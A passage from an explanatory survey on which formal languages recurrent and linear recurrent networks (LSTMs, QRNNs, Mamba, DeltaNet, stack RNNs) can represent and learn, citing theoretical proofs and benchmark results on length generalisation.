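Merrill and colleagues apply the test to a counter that stops at zero: the number of a's minus the number of b's, or 0 if that is negative. Part of its table is:

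| Prefix | no suffix | b | bb | bbb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| aa | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| aaa | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each new row has a nonzero entry in a column where all earlier rows have 0, so it can't be a weighted sum of them. The rank is therefore infinite, so no weighted automaton computes this function. A saturated LSTM does compute it on strings of a's followed by b's. Its gates depend on the previous hidden state, which shows whether the counter in the cell is at 0, so the input gate can close when a b arrives and the counter is at 0.

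The quasi-recurrent neural network, or QRNN, is a cheaper relative of the LSTM whose gates depend only on the last few input symbols. It has counters but can't react to their values, and it is rationally recurrent. The placements are:

| Memory in bits | Rationally recurrent | Not rationally recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Elman, GRU, convolutional networks | Impossible |
| Order of log n | QRNN | LSTM |
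| Order of n | General weighted automata | Networks with a stack |

Rational recurrence is not a weakness in itself. A weighted automaton can read a binary string as a number, turning 101 into 5, by doubling a running value and adding each new bit. That value grows exponentially with the length of the string. Elman and GRU states never exceed 1, and QRNN and LSTM cells grow at most linearly, so none of these networks can compute the value.

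For recognising languages, the classifier that reads the final state matters too. As a QRNN reads the last b's of aⁿbⁿ and one b too many, its counter passes through 1, 0 and −1. A single linear threshold cannot accept the middle value and reject both neighbours, but a two-layer classifier can. No classifier helps with the language of strings that begin with some aⁿbⁿ, n at least 1, and continue in any way. To see why, choose j much larger than the QRNN's window and compare

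- aʲbʲ aʲbʲ aʲbʲ, which is in the language
- aʲbʲ⁻¹ aʲbʲ⁺¹ aʲbʲ, which is not.

Both strings cause the same additions and subtractions in a different order, and any counter that resets does so again in their shared ending, so the final counters are identical. An LSTM avoids this by recording when the count reaches 0 and protecting that record from later input. A second QRNN layer also solves the problem, except for the empty string.

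Merrill and colleagues trained networks on strings of length 64 and tested them on lengths up to 2,048. In their corrected results, the LSTM and the two-layer QRNN reached similar accuracy on this language, and the one-layer QRNN did worse with either classifier. This ranking matches the prediction of the saturated theory, though the trained networks were not saturated.

Without saturation, the same amount of memory can support harder computations. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies RNNs with values of about log n bits and any nonlinear update made from basic arithmetic. It shows that these networks can solve only problems in the class L, those that a Turing machine can solve with working memory proportional to log n. It also shows that they can solve some of the hardest problems in L, which networks with a linear update probably cannot.

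Recurrent networks with only log n bits of memory still can't recognise every language in L. Dyck-2 is in L because a Turing machine can reread its input, but a recurrent network reads each symbol once and can't store an unlimited list of open brackets in log n bits.

### Nested brackets with a depth limit

Natural language may not need an unlimited list. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people rarely nest clauses in the middle of other clauses more than three deep. It defines Dyck-(k,m) as the strings of Dyck-k, which has k kinds of bracket, that never have more than m brackets open at once.

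Dyck-(k,m) is regular, although it looks context-free. With at most m brackets open, there are only 1 + k + k² + … + kᵐ possible lists of open brackets to remember, and a finite automaton can have a state for each. For two kinds of bracket and depth three, that makes 15 states, plus one for rejected strings. The strings can still be arbitrarily long, and a bracket can close arbitrarily far from where it opened, as in ([][][][]).

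Turning this automaton into a network in the naive way takes at least one unit per state, so the number of units grows at least as fast as kᵐ. Hewitt and colleagues instead divide the hidden state into m slots and use them as a stack. In their LSTM, slot 1 is the bottom of the stack and the gates do the work:

- To push an opening bracket, the input gate opens only at the first free slot, and the forget gate keeps everything else.
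- To pop, the forget gate erases only the topmost full slot.
- The output gate exposes only the top slot, so that the network can tell which closing bracket may come next.

An Elman network has no gates, and it must use the same matrix U for both pushing and popping. Hewitt and colleagues therefore give it two regions, each large enough for the whole stack. At every step, the network computes the pushed stack in one region and the popped stack in the other. The current symbol adds a large negative number to every unit in the wrong region, which sets those units to 0.

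Each slot could use k units, one for each kind of bracket, but a binary code needs only about log₂ k. The output layer takes weighted sums, and a sum meant to detect the code 01 scores just as highly on 11. Storing each code along with its complement fixes this, because 0110 shares two 1s with itself but only one with 1100. In total, the Elman network needs 6m⌈log₂ k⌉ − 2m units and the LSTM needs 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For 100,000 kinds of bracket and depth three, the LSTM needs 150 units, compared with the paper's estimate of 10²⁰ for the naive construction.

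No recurrent design can use far fewer units. The network must distinguish all kᵐ full stacks of m symbols drawn from k types, but d units of p bits each have only 2ᵈᵖ states between them, so d must be at least (m log₂ k) / p.

Trained LSTMs of these sizes also learned the task. Hewitt and colleagues used up to 128 kinds of bracket and depths of three and five, and tested on strings up to twice as long as those in training. After 20 million training symbols, the networks' error in predicting the right closing bracket was below 0.0001 in every setting. The largest setting has about 34 billion different full stacks, so training could have included fewer than one in a thousand of them, and the network can't have learned them one at a time.

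Svete, Chan and Cotterell (2024), in *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs*, show that the compression comes from how the automaton stores and updates symbols, not from recurrent networks being especially suited to hierarchy. It works for any automaton that stores a fixed number of symbols in slots and updates them with a few simple operations, such as shifting all of them by one place, as long as the output layer can compute the required probabilities.

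An n-gram model, which predicts each symbol from the n − 1 before it, can meet these conditions without any nesting. At each step, it shifts every stored symbol along, discards the oldest and inserts the newest. With an alphabet of K symbols, it needs (n − 1)⌈log₂(K + 1)⌉ units, although as an automaton it has Kⁿ⁻¹ states. An n-gram model whose probabilities are unrelated from one context to the next doesn't meet the condition on probabilities, and needs a number of units proportional to K.

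The number of states is therefore a poor guide to the size of network needed to represent a regular language. Svete and colleagues suspect that networks are biased towards languages they can represent compactly, but they prove nothing about the results of training.

### Attaching a stack or a tape

A network needs memory that grows with the input to handle nesting of any depth. It can use a stack outside its hidden state, but an ordinary stack is hard to train with. Gradient descent needs the output to change gradually as the weights change, and switching between pushing and popping changes it abruptly. In *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, Joulin and Mikolov (2015) avoid this by letting the network push and pop at the same time and taking a weighted average of the results.

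At each step, the hidden layer produces a new value v and three probabilities that sum to one, for pushing, popping and leaving the stack alone. If s₀ is the old top of the stack and s₁ the item below it, the new top is

p(push) · v + p(pop) · s₁ + p(keep) · s₀

Every deeper position i is a similar mixture of its neighbours:

p(push) · sᵢ₋₁ + p(pop) · sᵢ₊₁ + p(keep) · sᵢ

The hidden layer receives the top few items on the stack along with the next input symbol. The stack has no weights of its own, so training adjusts only the network that controls it.

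Suppose the stack holds 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 from the top down, the new value is 0.9, and the probabilities are 0.8 for pushing and 0.1 each for popping and keeping. The new top is 0.72 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.80, and the item below it is 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.26. Pushing with probability 1 would have given 0.9 and 0.2. Such errors accumulate over a long string, so Joulin and Mikolov round the probabilities to a definite choice at test time, which partly solves the problem.

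One network can control several stacks. Joulin and Mikolov describe a network with two that learned sequences of the form aⁿb²ⁿ. The first stack grows with each a and shrinks with each b, so it is empty halfway through the b's. Until then, the network also adds an item to the second stack for each b, on top of a marker. It then removes these items one by one, and when the marker reappears, it predicts the start of the next sequence.

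A tape works in much the same way. Joulin and Mikolov use a list with a read/write head, and the network mixes the results of moving left, moving right and inserting a new item. The list can grow, whereas the neural Turing machine, an earlier design, has a tape of fixed size. *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (2022) points out that the neural Turing machine with finite precision is no more powerful than a finite automaton.

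Other stacks do not blend their items. *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Differentiable Nondeterministic Stacks* (2021) compares one such design to a cake with layers of different thickness. A push of strength 0.7 adds a layer 0.7 thick, and a pop of strength 0.4 removes a thickness of 0.4 from the top.

Neither averaging nor layering suits palindromes well, because a machine reading one has to allow for every possible middle. Averages lose information about which items belong together. If a stack is equally likely to hold 0, 0 or 1, 1, both positions average 0.5, and the same is true if it is equally likely to hold 0, 1 or 1, 0. *Learning Context-Free Languages with Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (2020) describes a network that instead keeps a probability distribution over the contents of the whole stack.

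According to *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs*, a version of the nondeterministic stack RNN can recognise every context-free language and the intersection of any finite number of them. Some of these intersections are not context-free. For example, aⁿbⁿcⁿ is not context-free, but it is the intersection of two context-free languages, aⁿbⁿcᵐ and aᵐbⁿcⁿ.

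## Which languages can linear recurrent networks recognise?

Like all recurrent networks with fixed precision, linear recurrent networks recognise only regular languages. Which regular languages they can recognise depends on the matrix that updates their state. The most common kind of linear network can recognise some languages whose automata have thousands of states, but not parity, whose automaton has two. Other kinds can in principle recognise every regular language.

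Developers now build these networks into large language models. Each layer follows the update

hₜ = A(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ)

The transition matrix A(xₜ) and the vector b(xₜ) may depend on the current input but not on the old state. A layer can apply non-linear functions to its state before passing the result to the next layer, but it does not feed that result back into its own state. In many designs the state is a matrix, and each of its columns follows this equation.

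*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) derives this update from the Elman network by removing the activation function σ. If A is also diagonal, each entry of the state follows the same rule as an LSTM's memory cell, except that the gates do not depend on the previous hidden state. The QRNN was an early network of this kind, and Mamba is a well-known recent one.

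Removing σ makes training faster because two linear updates combine into one:

A₂(A₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (A₂A₁)h + (A₂b₁ + b₂)

A computer can therefore combine neighbouring pairs of updates at the same time, then pairs of pairs, and so on. For 1,024 symbols this takes ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps. An LSTM can't use this method, because its gates depend on the previous state.

### Parity and the sign of one number

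A linear network can recognise parity with a single number h that starts at 0. When it reads a 0 it leaves h unchanged, and when it reads a 1 it replaces h with 1 − h. In the notation above, A(0) = 1, b(0) = 0, A(1) = −1 and b(1) = 1. On 1011, h takes the values 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the final value of 1 means the number of 1s in the input is odd.

Mamba can't do this because its gates, the diagonal entries of A, are never negative. On a string of 1s, each entry of the state follows h → ah + b with fixed a and b. Each change in h is a times the previous change, so if a is not negative, h can never turn back:

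| a | b | h after one to five 1s | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, 1.9375 | Approaches 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Grows without limit |
| −1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | Alternates |

At fixed precision, the first sequence stops changing once its steps are too small to represent. The second holds the exact count but needs more and more digits, and the network must still work out whether the count is even. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) allows unlimited digits before the point and a fixed number after it, and proves that non-negative gates fail even then. Each layer rescales its output to a standard size, so the difference between one large count and the next eventually disappears. The layer above then receives a constant input and fails in the same way, so adding layers does not help.

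The gate must also depend on the input. A gate fixed at −1 flips the state at every symbol, so the state tracks whether the string's length is even, whatever the symbols are. Every network that Sarrof and colleagues surveyed had gates that were either non-negative or fixed.

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) extend the proof to non-diagonal matrices in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*. If applying a matrix to a non-zero vector only multiplies the vector by a number, that number is an eigenvalue of the matrix. The eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are its diagonal entries. A network can recognise parity only if at least one layer has a transition matrix with a negative or complex eigenvalue. Grazzi and colleagues also trained diagonal networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. Networks with entries between 0 and 1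 did no better than guessing, while networks with entries between −1 and 1 scored perfectly.

### What non-negative gates can recognise

Non-negative gates, like an LSTM's forget gate, can keep an entry or erase it, so the network can store a bit for any length of time and then overwrite it.

Sarrof and colleagues illustrate this with the flip-flop language, in which every bit follows one of the instructions "write", "read" or "ignore". The bit after "read" must match the one after the latest "write". For example, "write 1, ignore 0, read 1" is in the language, but "write 1, ignore 0, read 0" is not. Two layers are enough to recognise the language. The first stores the latest instruction, and the second stores a bit, which it replaces with the incoming one only if that instruction was "write".

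By the Krohn-Rhodes theorem, automata for star-free languages can be built entirely from one-bit memories like this one, without the groups that modular counting requires. Sarrof and colleagues use the theorem to prove that networks with non-negative, input-dependent gates can model a regular language at finite precision if and only if it is star-free.

Whether Mamba can recognise a language therefore depends little on the size of the language's automaton, so favouring languages that suit Mamba would be different from favouring small automata.

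The same networks can also count, as an LSTM can, if the values they store can grow. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, likewise find that state space models, which include Mamba, recognise some non-regular languages if their precision is unbounded.

### Why counting modulo 3 needs a rotation

Negative entries in a diagonal matrix let a linear recurrent network solve parity but not count modulo 3. A diagonal matrix updates each entry of the state separately, by z → az + b. If a is positive, this map keeps any set of numbers in the same order, and if a is negative, it reverses their order. A counter with the values 1, 2 and 3 would have to send them to 2, 3 and 1, which is neither the original order nor its reverse.

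Nowak and colleagues point out that the argument still holds with floating-point rounding, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. Adding layers does not help either, because the integers modulo 3 under addition form one of the indivisible groups in the Krohn–Rhodes theorem.

With two entries that can mix, the problem is easy. The matrix

| | |
|---|---|
| −1/2 | −√3/2 |
| √3/2 | −1/2 |

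rotates a point by 120° around the origin, so three steps bring it back to where it started. Its eigenvalues are complex, because a rotation by 120° preserves no direction in the plane.

Grazzi and colleagues prove that networks need non-triangular matrices to count modulo any number that is not a power of two. A real triangular matrix, which has only zeros on one side of its diagonal, has only real eigenvalues. Powers of two are an exception because each layer can track one binary digit of the count, as in the earlier example of counting modulo 4.

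### Building rotations from reflections

A full matrix for every symbol would be expensive to compute and multiply. DeltaNet uses a cheaper form,

A = I − βkkᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and k is a vector of length 1, called the key, that the network computes from the input. This matrix multiplies the part of the state that lies along k by 1 − β and leaves the rest alone. In the original design β lies between 0 and 1, so the network can erase some or all of what it has stored under a key before it writes something new. Grazzi and colleagues raise the upper limit to 2. The factor 1 − β can then reach −1, which makes the matrix a reflection.

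*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the key (1, −1)/√2. If β is 1, the matrix replaces both entries of the state with their average, so (3, 5) becomes (4, 4). If β is 2, it swaps them, so (3, 5) becomes (5, 3). Unlike averaging, swapping keeps the information about which entry was larger.

Two successive reflections can make a rotation. For example, swapping the first two entries of (a, b, c) gives (b, a, c), then swapping the last two gives (b, c, a). Together, the swaps shift every entry by one place, and doing this three times restores the original order. DeltaProduct, a generalisation of DeltaNet, can apply several such reflections for each symbol. Any rearrangement of k objects takes at most k − 1 swaps, so k − 1 reflections per symbol are enough to track these rearrangements.

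| Transition matrix | Example | Parity | Counting modulo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, entries from 0 to 1 | Mamba | No | No |
| Diagonal, entries from −1 to 1 | Mamba with the wider range | Yes | No |
| One factor, β up to 1 | Original DeltaNet | No | No |
| One factor, β up to 2 | DeltaNet with the wider range | Yes | Not in one layer |
| Two or more factors, β up to 2 | DeltaProduct | Yes | Yes |

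A single DeltaNet layer can't count modulo 3 on a string of 1s because it applies the same reflection at each step, which can only alternate between two states. Two layers can do it if the first layer's output controls when the second switches between two different reflections.

Grazzi and colleagues prove that networks of this kind can recognise every regular language, given enough factors per symbol. In ordinary language modelling, with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, the wider range gave results comparable to the original range, and DeltaNet became better at predicting code and mathematical text.

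RWKV-7, another recent linear network, also uses non-diagonal, input-dependent matrices, and Merrill and colleagues list it among the designs that gain state-tracking power this way.

### The same network in integers

The table above assumes floating-point numbers. Nowak and colleagues found that a linear update without negative entries can track parity if it uses unsigned integers that wrap around. With 8 bits, for example, 256 becomes 0. If the network adds 128 for every 1 it reads, its state alternates between 0 and 128. The argument about order no longer applies, because adding 128 turns 127 into 255 and 128 into 0, which reverses their order.

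Adding 64 instead lets a single layer count modulo 4, whereas the floating-point version with negative entries needs two layers. With enough layers, the two versions recognise the same languages.

The paper's abstract overstates the result by extending it to every even modulus. A corollary in the appendix rules out every modulus that is not a power of two, in either number format. A network that could count modulo 6, for example, could also count modulo 3, but affine updates on wrapping integers can only produce cycles whose lengths are powers of two.

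### Circuits and hard state tracking

Circuit complexity gives a second limit on diagonal networks, which holds even if their precision grows with log n. TC⁰ is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits of fixed depth can solve using gates that test whether enough of their inputs are 1. NC¹ is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates can solve if their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. NC¹ contains TC⁰, and most researchers believe it is larger, though nobody has proved it.

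Every regular language is in NC¹, and some are as hard as any problem in the class. The standard example is tracking five objects through a sequence of rearrangements, which form the group S₅. As Grazzi and colleagues recount, diagonal linear networks can only solve problems in TC⁰. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no such network of fixed depth can solve this tracking problem for sequences of every length.

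The same limit applies to transformers, the standard architecture of large language models. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to look back at all earlier symbols, rather than carrying a fixed-size state. They can go beyond TC⁰ if they write out intermediate steps before answering.

Parity is in TC⁰, so the TC⁰ limit doesn't explain why Mamba fails on it. Mamba fails because its gates can't be negative and its precision is limited.

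DeltaNet with the wider range can track S₅ when each rearrangement is a single swap. According to Merrill and colleagues, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 can solve some problems that are complete for PNC¹, a class between NC¹ and L, but no problems outside PNC¹.

### Depth and multiplication

Adding layers increases a linear network's memory, but it cannot replace a transition matrix that depends on the input. In *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs*, Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026) first study networks that apply the same matrix at every step. With L layers of n units each, such a network can output at each step what it read up to L(n − 1) steps earlier.

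For a delay of 12 steps, three layers of five units are enough, whereas a single layer needs 13 units. The deep network has fewer weights and biases (145, compared with 195) because the number of weights grows with the square of a layer's width. For a fixed total number of units, however, the single wide layer is more powerful.

Lizaire and colleagues then let the network multiply entries of the input by entries of the state. If each symbol has its own input unit, the network has a separate transition matrix for each symbol, as the sign flip for parity requires. They prove that a single layer of this kind can compute some functions that no deep network with a fixed matrix can, even one with non-linear functions between its layers. The functions in their proof require state tracking.

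### What training finds

A suitable setting of the weights is not always one that training finds, or finds accurately enough for long strings. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M2RNN*, tested this on S₃, the six rearrangements of three objects. They trained four networks on sequences of length 128 and tested them on lengths up to 512. One was M2RNN, their own design, which has a non-linear update and a matrix as its state:

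Zₜ = tanh(Hₜ₋₁W + kₜvₜᵀ)

Hₜ = fₜHₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ)Zₜ

Here kₜ, vₜ and the gate fₜ depend on the input, while W is fixed after training.

| Network | Update | Result on S₃ |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | Non-linear | At least 99.5% accuracy up to length 512 |
| M2RNN | Non-linear | At least 99.5% accuracy up to length 512 |
| Gated DeltaProduct, two factors | Linear | Nearly perfect up to length 256, then worse |
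| Gated DeltaNet, one factor | Linear | Did not learn the task |

The gated versions of DeltaNet and DeltaProduct also decay the state at each step, and both networks in this test had the wider range of eigenvalues. In theory, two factors are enough for S₃, so Gated DeltaProduct's failure beyond length 256 is a failure of learning.

One possible reason is that small errors accumulate in a linear update. If the decay factor is 0.99 instead of 1, about 28% of the original state remains after 128 steps and only 0.6% after 512. A non-linear update can pull the state back at each step towards a few fixed values, which act like the states of an automaton. The LSTM that miscounted on long strings of aⁿbⁿ had a similar problem because its gates were not exactly 0 or 1.

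The non-linear networks are slower to train because they must process each sequence one symbol at a time. Mishra and colleagues limit the slowdown by using M2RNN for a single layer in a model that otherwise combines attention with Gated DeltaNet. Training speed stays within 6% of that of the model without M2RNN.

In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) report better results for a linear network. They turned the S₅ task into short Python sessions in which commands rearrange the values of variables and occasional print statements reveal some of them. The models had to predict the next piece of text, as language models do. DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task in all five training runs and kept tracking the variables in sessions longer than those in training, but a transformer and the original DeltaNet did not.

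This seems to conflict with Gated DeltaNet's failure on the smaller group S₃. A likely explanation is that a Python command is several symbols long, so the network can apply several reflections per rearrangement. In the S₃ test, each rearrangement was a single symbol.

Siems and colleagues also identified which part of their trained DeltaNet does the tracking. Each layer has several heads, which are parallel copies of the update with their own keys. After training, one head in layer 12 consistently set β to about 2, which makes its update a reflection, the mechanism that the theory describes. Restricting β to the original range in that head sharply reduced accuracy, while doing so in any other head made no difference.

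### Recall and hybrid models

Tracking a state well does not help a network look up an arbitrary earlier item. Suppose the input is a list of m bits followed by a request for one of them. The network must store all m bits, as it must when comparing two strings, so a recurrent network with a state of fixed size fails once m is large enough. Attention avoids this limit by keeping the whole input available.

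Merrill and colleagues compared a transformer, a linear network made of Gated DeltaNet layers and a hybrid of the two on small programs. In one task, each model had to track five variables through up to 128 updates. The linear network and the hybrid stayed nearly perfect, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly. Without negative eigenvalues, the linear network scored about 0.22 at 128 updates, close to the 0.2 expected from guessing.

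The ranking changed when the task was to look up one bit in a list. The transformer and the hybrid had perfect or near-perfect accuracy, but the linear network's accuracy fell to 0.83 for lists of 64 bits and 0.68 for lists of 128, where guessing gives 0.5. Only the hybrid stayed accurate on a third task, which required tracking variables and then using one of them to look up a bit.

In *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, Steifer (2026) proves a similar separation without assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. In the task, the model reads n bits and must combine their parity with one bit that it looks up. A hybrid can answer without writing out any intermediate steps. A network with only Gated DeltaNet layers needs at least n − 1 bits of state, however many steps it writes out. An attention-only model with constant precision must write out a number of steps that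 grows as a power of the input length.

Merrill and colleagues then trained Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter language model with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. With 49% fewer training tokens, it matched the comparable transformer Olmo 3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

This is good evidence for hybrids but weaker evidence that state tracking explains their advantage. The paper's main example of the extra power is tracking variables in code. However, the hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on code after the first stage of training (17.1 against 19.6) and slightly higher after the next (32.9 against 32.1). Siems and colleagues also describe the gains from better state tracking on real tasks as modest so far.

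Merrill and colleagues argue that designers should make an architecture as expressive as they can while keeping it trainable and parallel, and rely on training's own bias towards simplicity to prevent overfitting. This is compatible with steering training towards simpler languages, because training can favour simple rules even when the network can represent complicated ones. But their argument does count against enforcing simplicity by choosing a weaker architecture.

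### Tracking a state that is only partly known

Real programs often hide some of their steps. If a program swaps two variables only when a random number is below 0.5, a reader of the code can't know whether the swap happened. Siems and colleagues model this with a probabilistic automaton whose state is sometimes partly revealed, for example by a print statement. The best a network can do is keep a probability for each possible state.

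Two operations update these probabilities. A random step multiplies them by a matrix, which a linear network can do exactly. A reveal sets the probability of every excluded state to 0 and then divides the rest by their sum, so they add up to 1. After the random swap, the two orders have probabilities (0.5, 0.5). If a print statement rules out the second, the probabilities become (0.5, 0) and then (1, 0).

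The division is not linear. A linear network can skip it and keep the proportions correct, but the numbers then shrink with every reveal. If each reveal excludes half of the remaining probability, the total rounds to 0 in 32-bit floating point after about 150 reveals. Siems and colleagues construct sequences on which the natural linear representation shrinks exponentially. A non-linear network can avoid this by rescaling its state at every step.

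## Which languages do trained networks generalise on?

Trained recurrent networks usually generalise to longer strings when the language is regular, and LSTMs also generalise on some languages that require only counting. For most other languages, the networks need a stack or a tape. These results agree fairly well with the theory. But the Chomsky hierarchy puts all regular languages on one level, and networks learn some of them far less reliably than others.

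### Fifteen tasks at three levels

Most later experiments respond to Delétang and colleagues, who trained 20,910 models on 15 string-transformation tasks. Training strings had 1 to 40 symbols and test strings had 41 to 500. They generated new strings throughout training, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain a failure.

A network's score is the percentage of output symbols it gets right, averaged over the test lengths. Delétang and colleagues trained each architecture from ten random starting points, reported the best score and counted 90% or more as success. The best score does not show how often training finds a solution.

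The table gives the scores on four of the tasks. "Duplicate string" means writing out the input twice, and "bucket sort" means sorting a string over an alphabet of five symbols. The Stack-RNN and Tape-RNN are plain recurrent networks with a stack or a tape attached.

| Task | Level | RNN | LSTM | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
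| Reverse string | Deterministic context-free | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Duplicate string | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |
| Bucket sort | Context-sensitive | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

Guessing gives 50% on the first three tasks and 20% on bucket sort.

Of the 15 tasks, the plain RNN solved only the four regular ones. The LSTM solved those and bucket sort. The Stack-RNN solved the regular tasks and three of the four deterministic context-free ones. The Tape-RNN solved all of these and four of the seven context-sensitive ones.

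The networks with a stack also used it as the theory suggests. To reverse a string, the Stack-RNN pushed symbols until the input ended and then popped them until the stack was empty. To evaluate arithmetic with brackets, it pushed its running result at each opening bracket and popped it at the closing one. On parity, it never pushed anything, so it worked as a finite automaton.

Some results do not fit the hierarchy. Bucket sort is classified as context-sensitive, but the LSTM solves it because there are only five possible symbols, so a network can count how often each one occurs and then write them out in order. The Tape-RNN scored lower than the LSTM, even though a tape can do anything that a set of counters can.

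Neither the Stack-RNN nor the Tape-RNN could solve equations, which is a deterministic context-free task. The network has to evaluate an expression for every possible value of an unknown and compare the results with an answer that comes only at the end. The Tape-RNN also reached only 58.5% on binary multiplication. The number of steps in the usual method grows with the square of the input's length, whereas the network takes a fixed number of steps per symbol. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks machines by their memory, regardless of how long they take.

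Delétang and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks, string lengths and training method they used. Even some of the successful networks became slightly less accurate on longer strings, probably because small numerical errors accumulated.

### Accepting strings instead of transforming them

To test languages rather than functions, Butoi and colleagues trained recognisers for 18 languages, several of which they adapted from the earlier tasks. For example, they turned string reversal into the task of recognising strings of the form w#wᴿ, where wᴿ is w backwards. They released the data as a benchmark called FLaRe (Formal Language Recognition).

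Each network had five layers and about 64,000 parameters, and trained on a fixed set of 10,000 strings. The training and test lengths were similar to those in the earlier study, but about 8% of the test strings were no longer than the training strings. The table shows the percentage of test strings that the best of 40 trained networks classified correctly:

| Language | Level | RNN | LSTM | Transformer |
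|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Regular | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Cycle navigation | Regular | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Majority (more 1s than 0s) | Deterministic context-free | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversal with a marker, w#wᴿ | Deterministic context-free | 95 | 95 | 87 |
| Binary addition | Context-sensitive | 92 | 92 | 88 |
| Bucket sort | Context-sensitive | 96 | 83 | 88 |

The scores above 90% on the harder languages are less impressive than they look. Half of the test strings belong to the language, and about a quarter are random strings, which are often easy to reject. For w#wᴿ, a recogniser that only checked whether the marker was in the middle would score above 90%, because it would fail only on edited strings whose halves still had equal length. On binary addition, the RNN and the LSTM misclassified only correctly formatted sums with wrong answers. Butoi and colleagues therefore count only perfect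 accuracy as success.

By that standard, the networks succeeded only on regular languages and majority. Majority takes a single counter, so it fits the theory that LSTMs can count. (The Transformer's score is just under 100% before rounding.) The overall picture is similar to that of the earlier study, but several results changed:

- On bucket sort, the LSTM fell from 99.3% to 83%, and the plain RNN overtook it. Counters should help here, and Butoi and colleagues describe the result as surprising.
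- In cycle navigation, a string lists moves around a ring of five positions and ends with the final position. The RNN and the LSTM had both produced this position perfectly in the earlier study. As recognisers, all three architectures had trouble rejecting strings that ended with the wrong position. Larger networks, more data and more near-miss examples did not help.
- Even pairs is the set of binary strings whose first and last symbols match. In runs where the validation strings were no longer than the training strings, Transformers averaged 99%, LSTMs 83% and plain RNNs 60%. The averages in the earlier study had favoured the recurrent networks.

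The change from transforming strings to recognising them may not be the only cause. The new networks also had more layers, used dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) and were trained on a fixed set of strings instead of an endless supply.

With the short validation strings, plain RNNs averaged 71% on parity and LSTMs averaged 90%, although the best networks of each kind in the other runs reached 100%. So training does not reliably find the two-state automaton for parity, even in networks that can represent it.

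Butoi and colleagues did not test networks with a stack or a tape, so the evidence that such memory lets trained networks go beyond counting still comes from the tasks in which networks transform strings.

### Differences among regular languages

The 1,800 languages of the MLRegTest benchmark are all regular, so the Chomsky hierarchy doesn't capture the differences between them. Van der Poel and colleagues trained plain RNNs, GRUs, LSTMs and Transformers on each language with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 strings, which gave 21,600 trained networks. The training strings had 20 to 29 symbols. They tested each network on four sets of strings, which were either about as long as the training strings or longer (31 to 50 symbols), and either random or "adversarial". The adversarial strings came in pairs that differed by a single edit, with only one string of each pair in the language.

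| Test strings | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Short, random | 94.4% |
| Long, random | 88.8% |
| Short, adversarial | 78.1% |
| Long, adversarial | 73.4% |

Adversarial strings lowered accuracy by about 15 points, and longer strings by only about 5. A network can therefore do well on random strings, even long ones, without having learned exactly which strings belong to the language. Tests of length generalisation that use only random strings tend to overstate what networks have learned.

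The hardest languages were those that require counting modulo some number. Languages that require only this counting averaged 77.0%, and those that combine it with another condition averaged 78.1%. The other 14 classes, all star-free, had averages from 81.3% to 88.4%. The star-free boundary, which determines what Mamba can recognise in theory, therefore also matters in practice for networks that can represent every regular language.

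Among the star-free languages, however, more complex classes were not consistently harder. Networks had their highest average, 88.4%, on the languages that are star-free but belong to none of the simpler classes. They averaged 86.2% on the strictly local languages, which only forbid certain substrings. Van der Poel and colleagues suspect that the 30 languages they chose for the star-free class happened to be easy.

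The size of a language's smallest automaton was a poor predictor of accuracy too. The automata had between 2 and 613 states, but the rank correlation between size and accuracy was −0.10, or −0.17 with the largest training set. (A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy always fell as automaton size rose.) Parity helps explain this because it needs only two states but is hard to learn. Size mattered more for the best-trained networks. For GRUs with the largest training set, the correlation on short adversarial strings was −0.50.

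GRUs had the highest overall average, at 90.6%, compared with 82.6% for Transformers, 82.5% for LSTMs and 79.0% for plain RNNs. Unlike LSTMs, GRUs cannot in theory count without limit, but regular languages don't require this ability. In one task, the networks had to check for an even number of a's in strings from a 16-letter alphabet after training on only 1,000 examples. On long adversarial strings for this task, the GRU scored 99.96% and the Transformer 80.92%, while the LSTM and the plain RNN did no better than guessing. The GRUs also had the fewest parameters. However, each architecture used one group of settings for all languages, and the GRU's learning rate was 100 times that of the others, so the ranking may partly reflect how the networks were trained.

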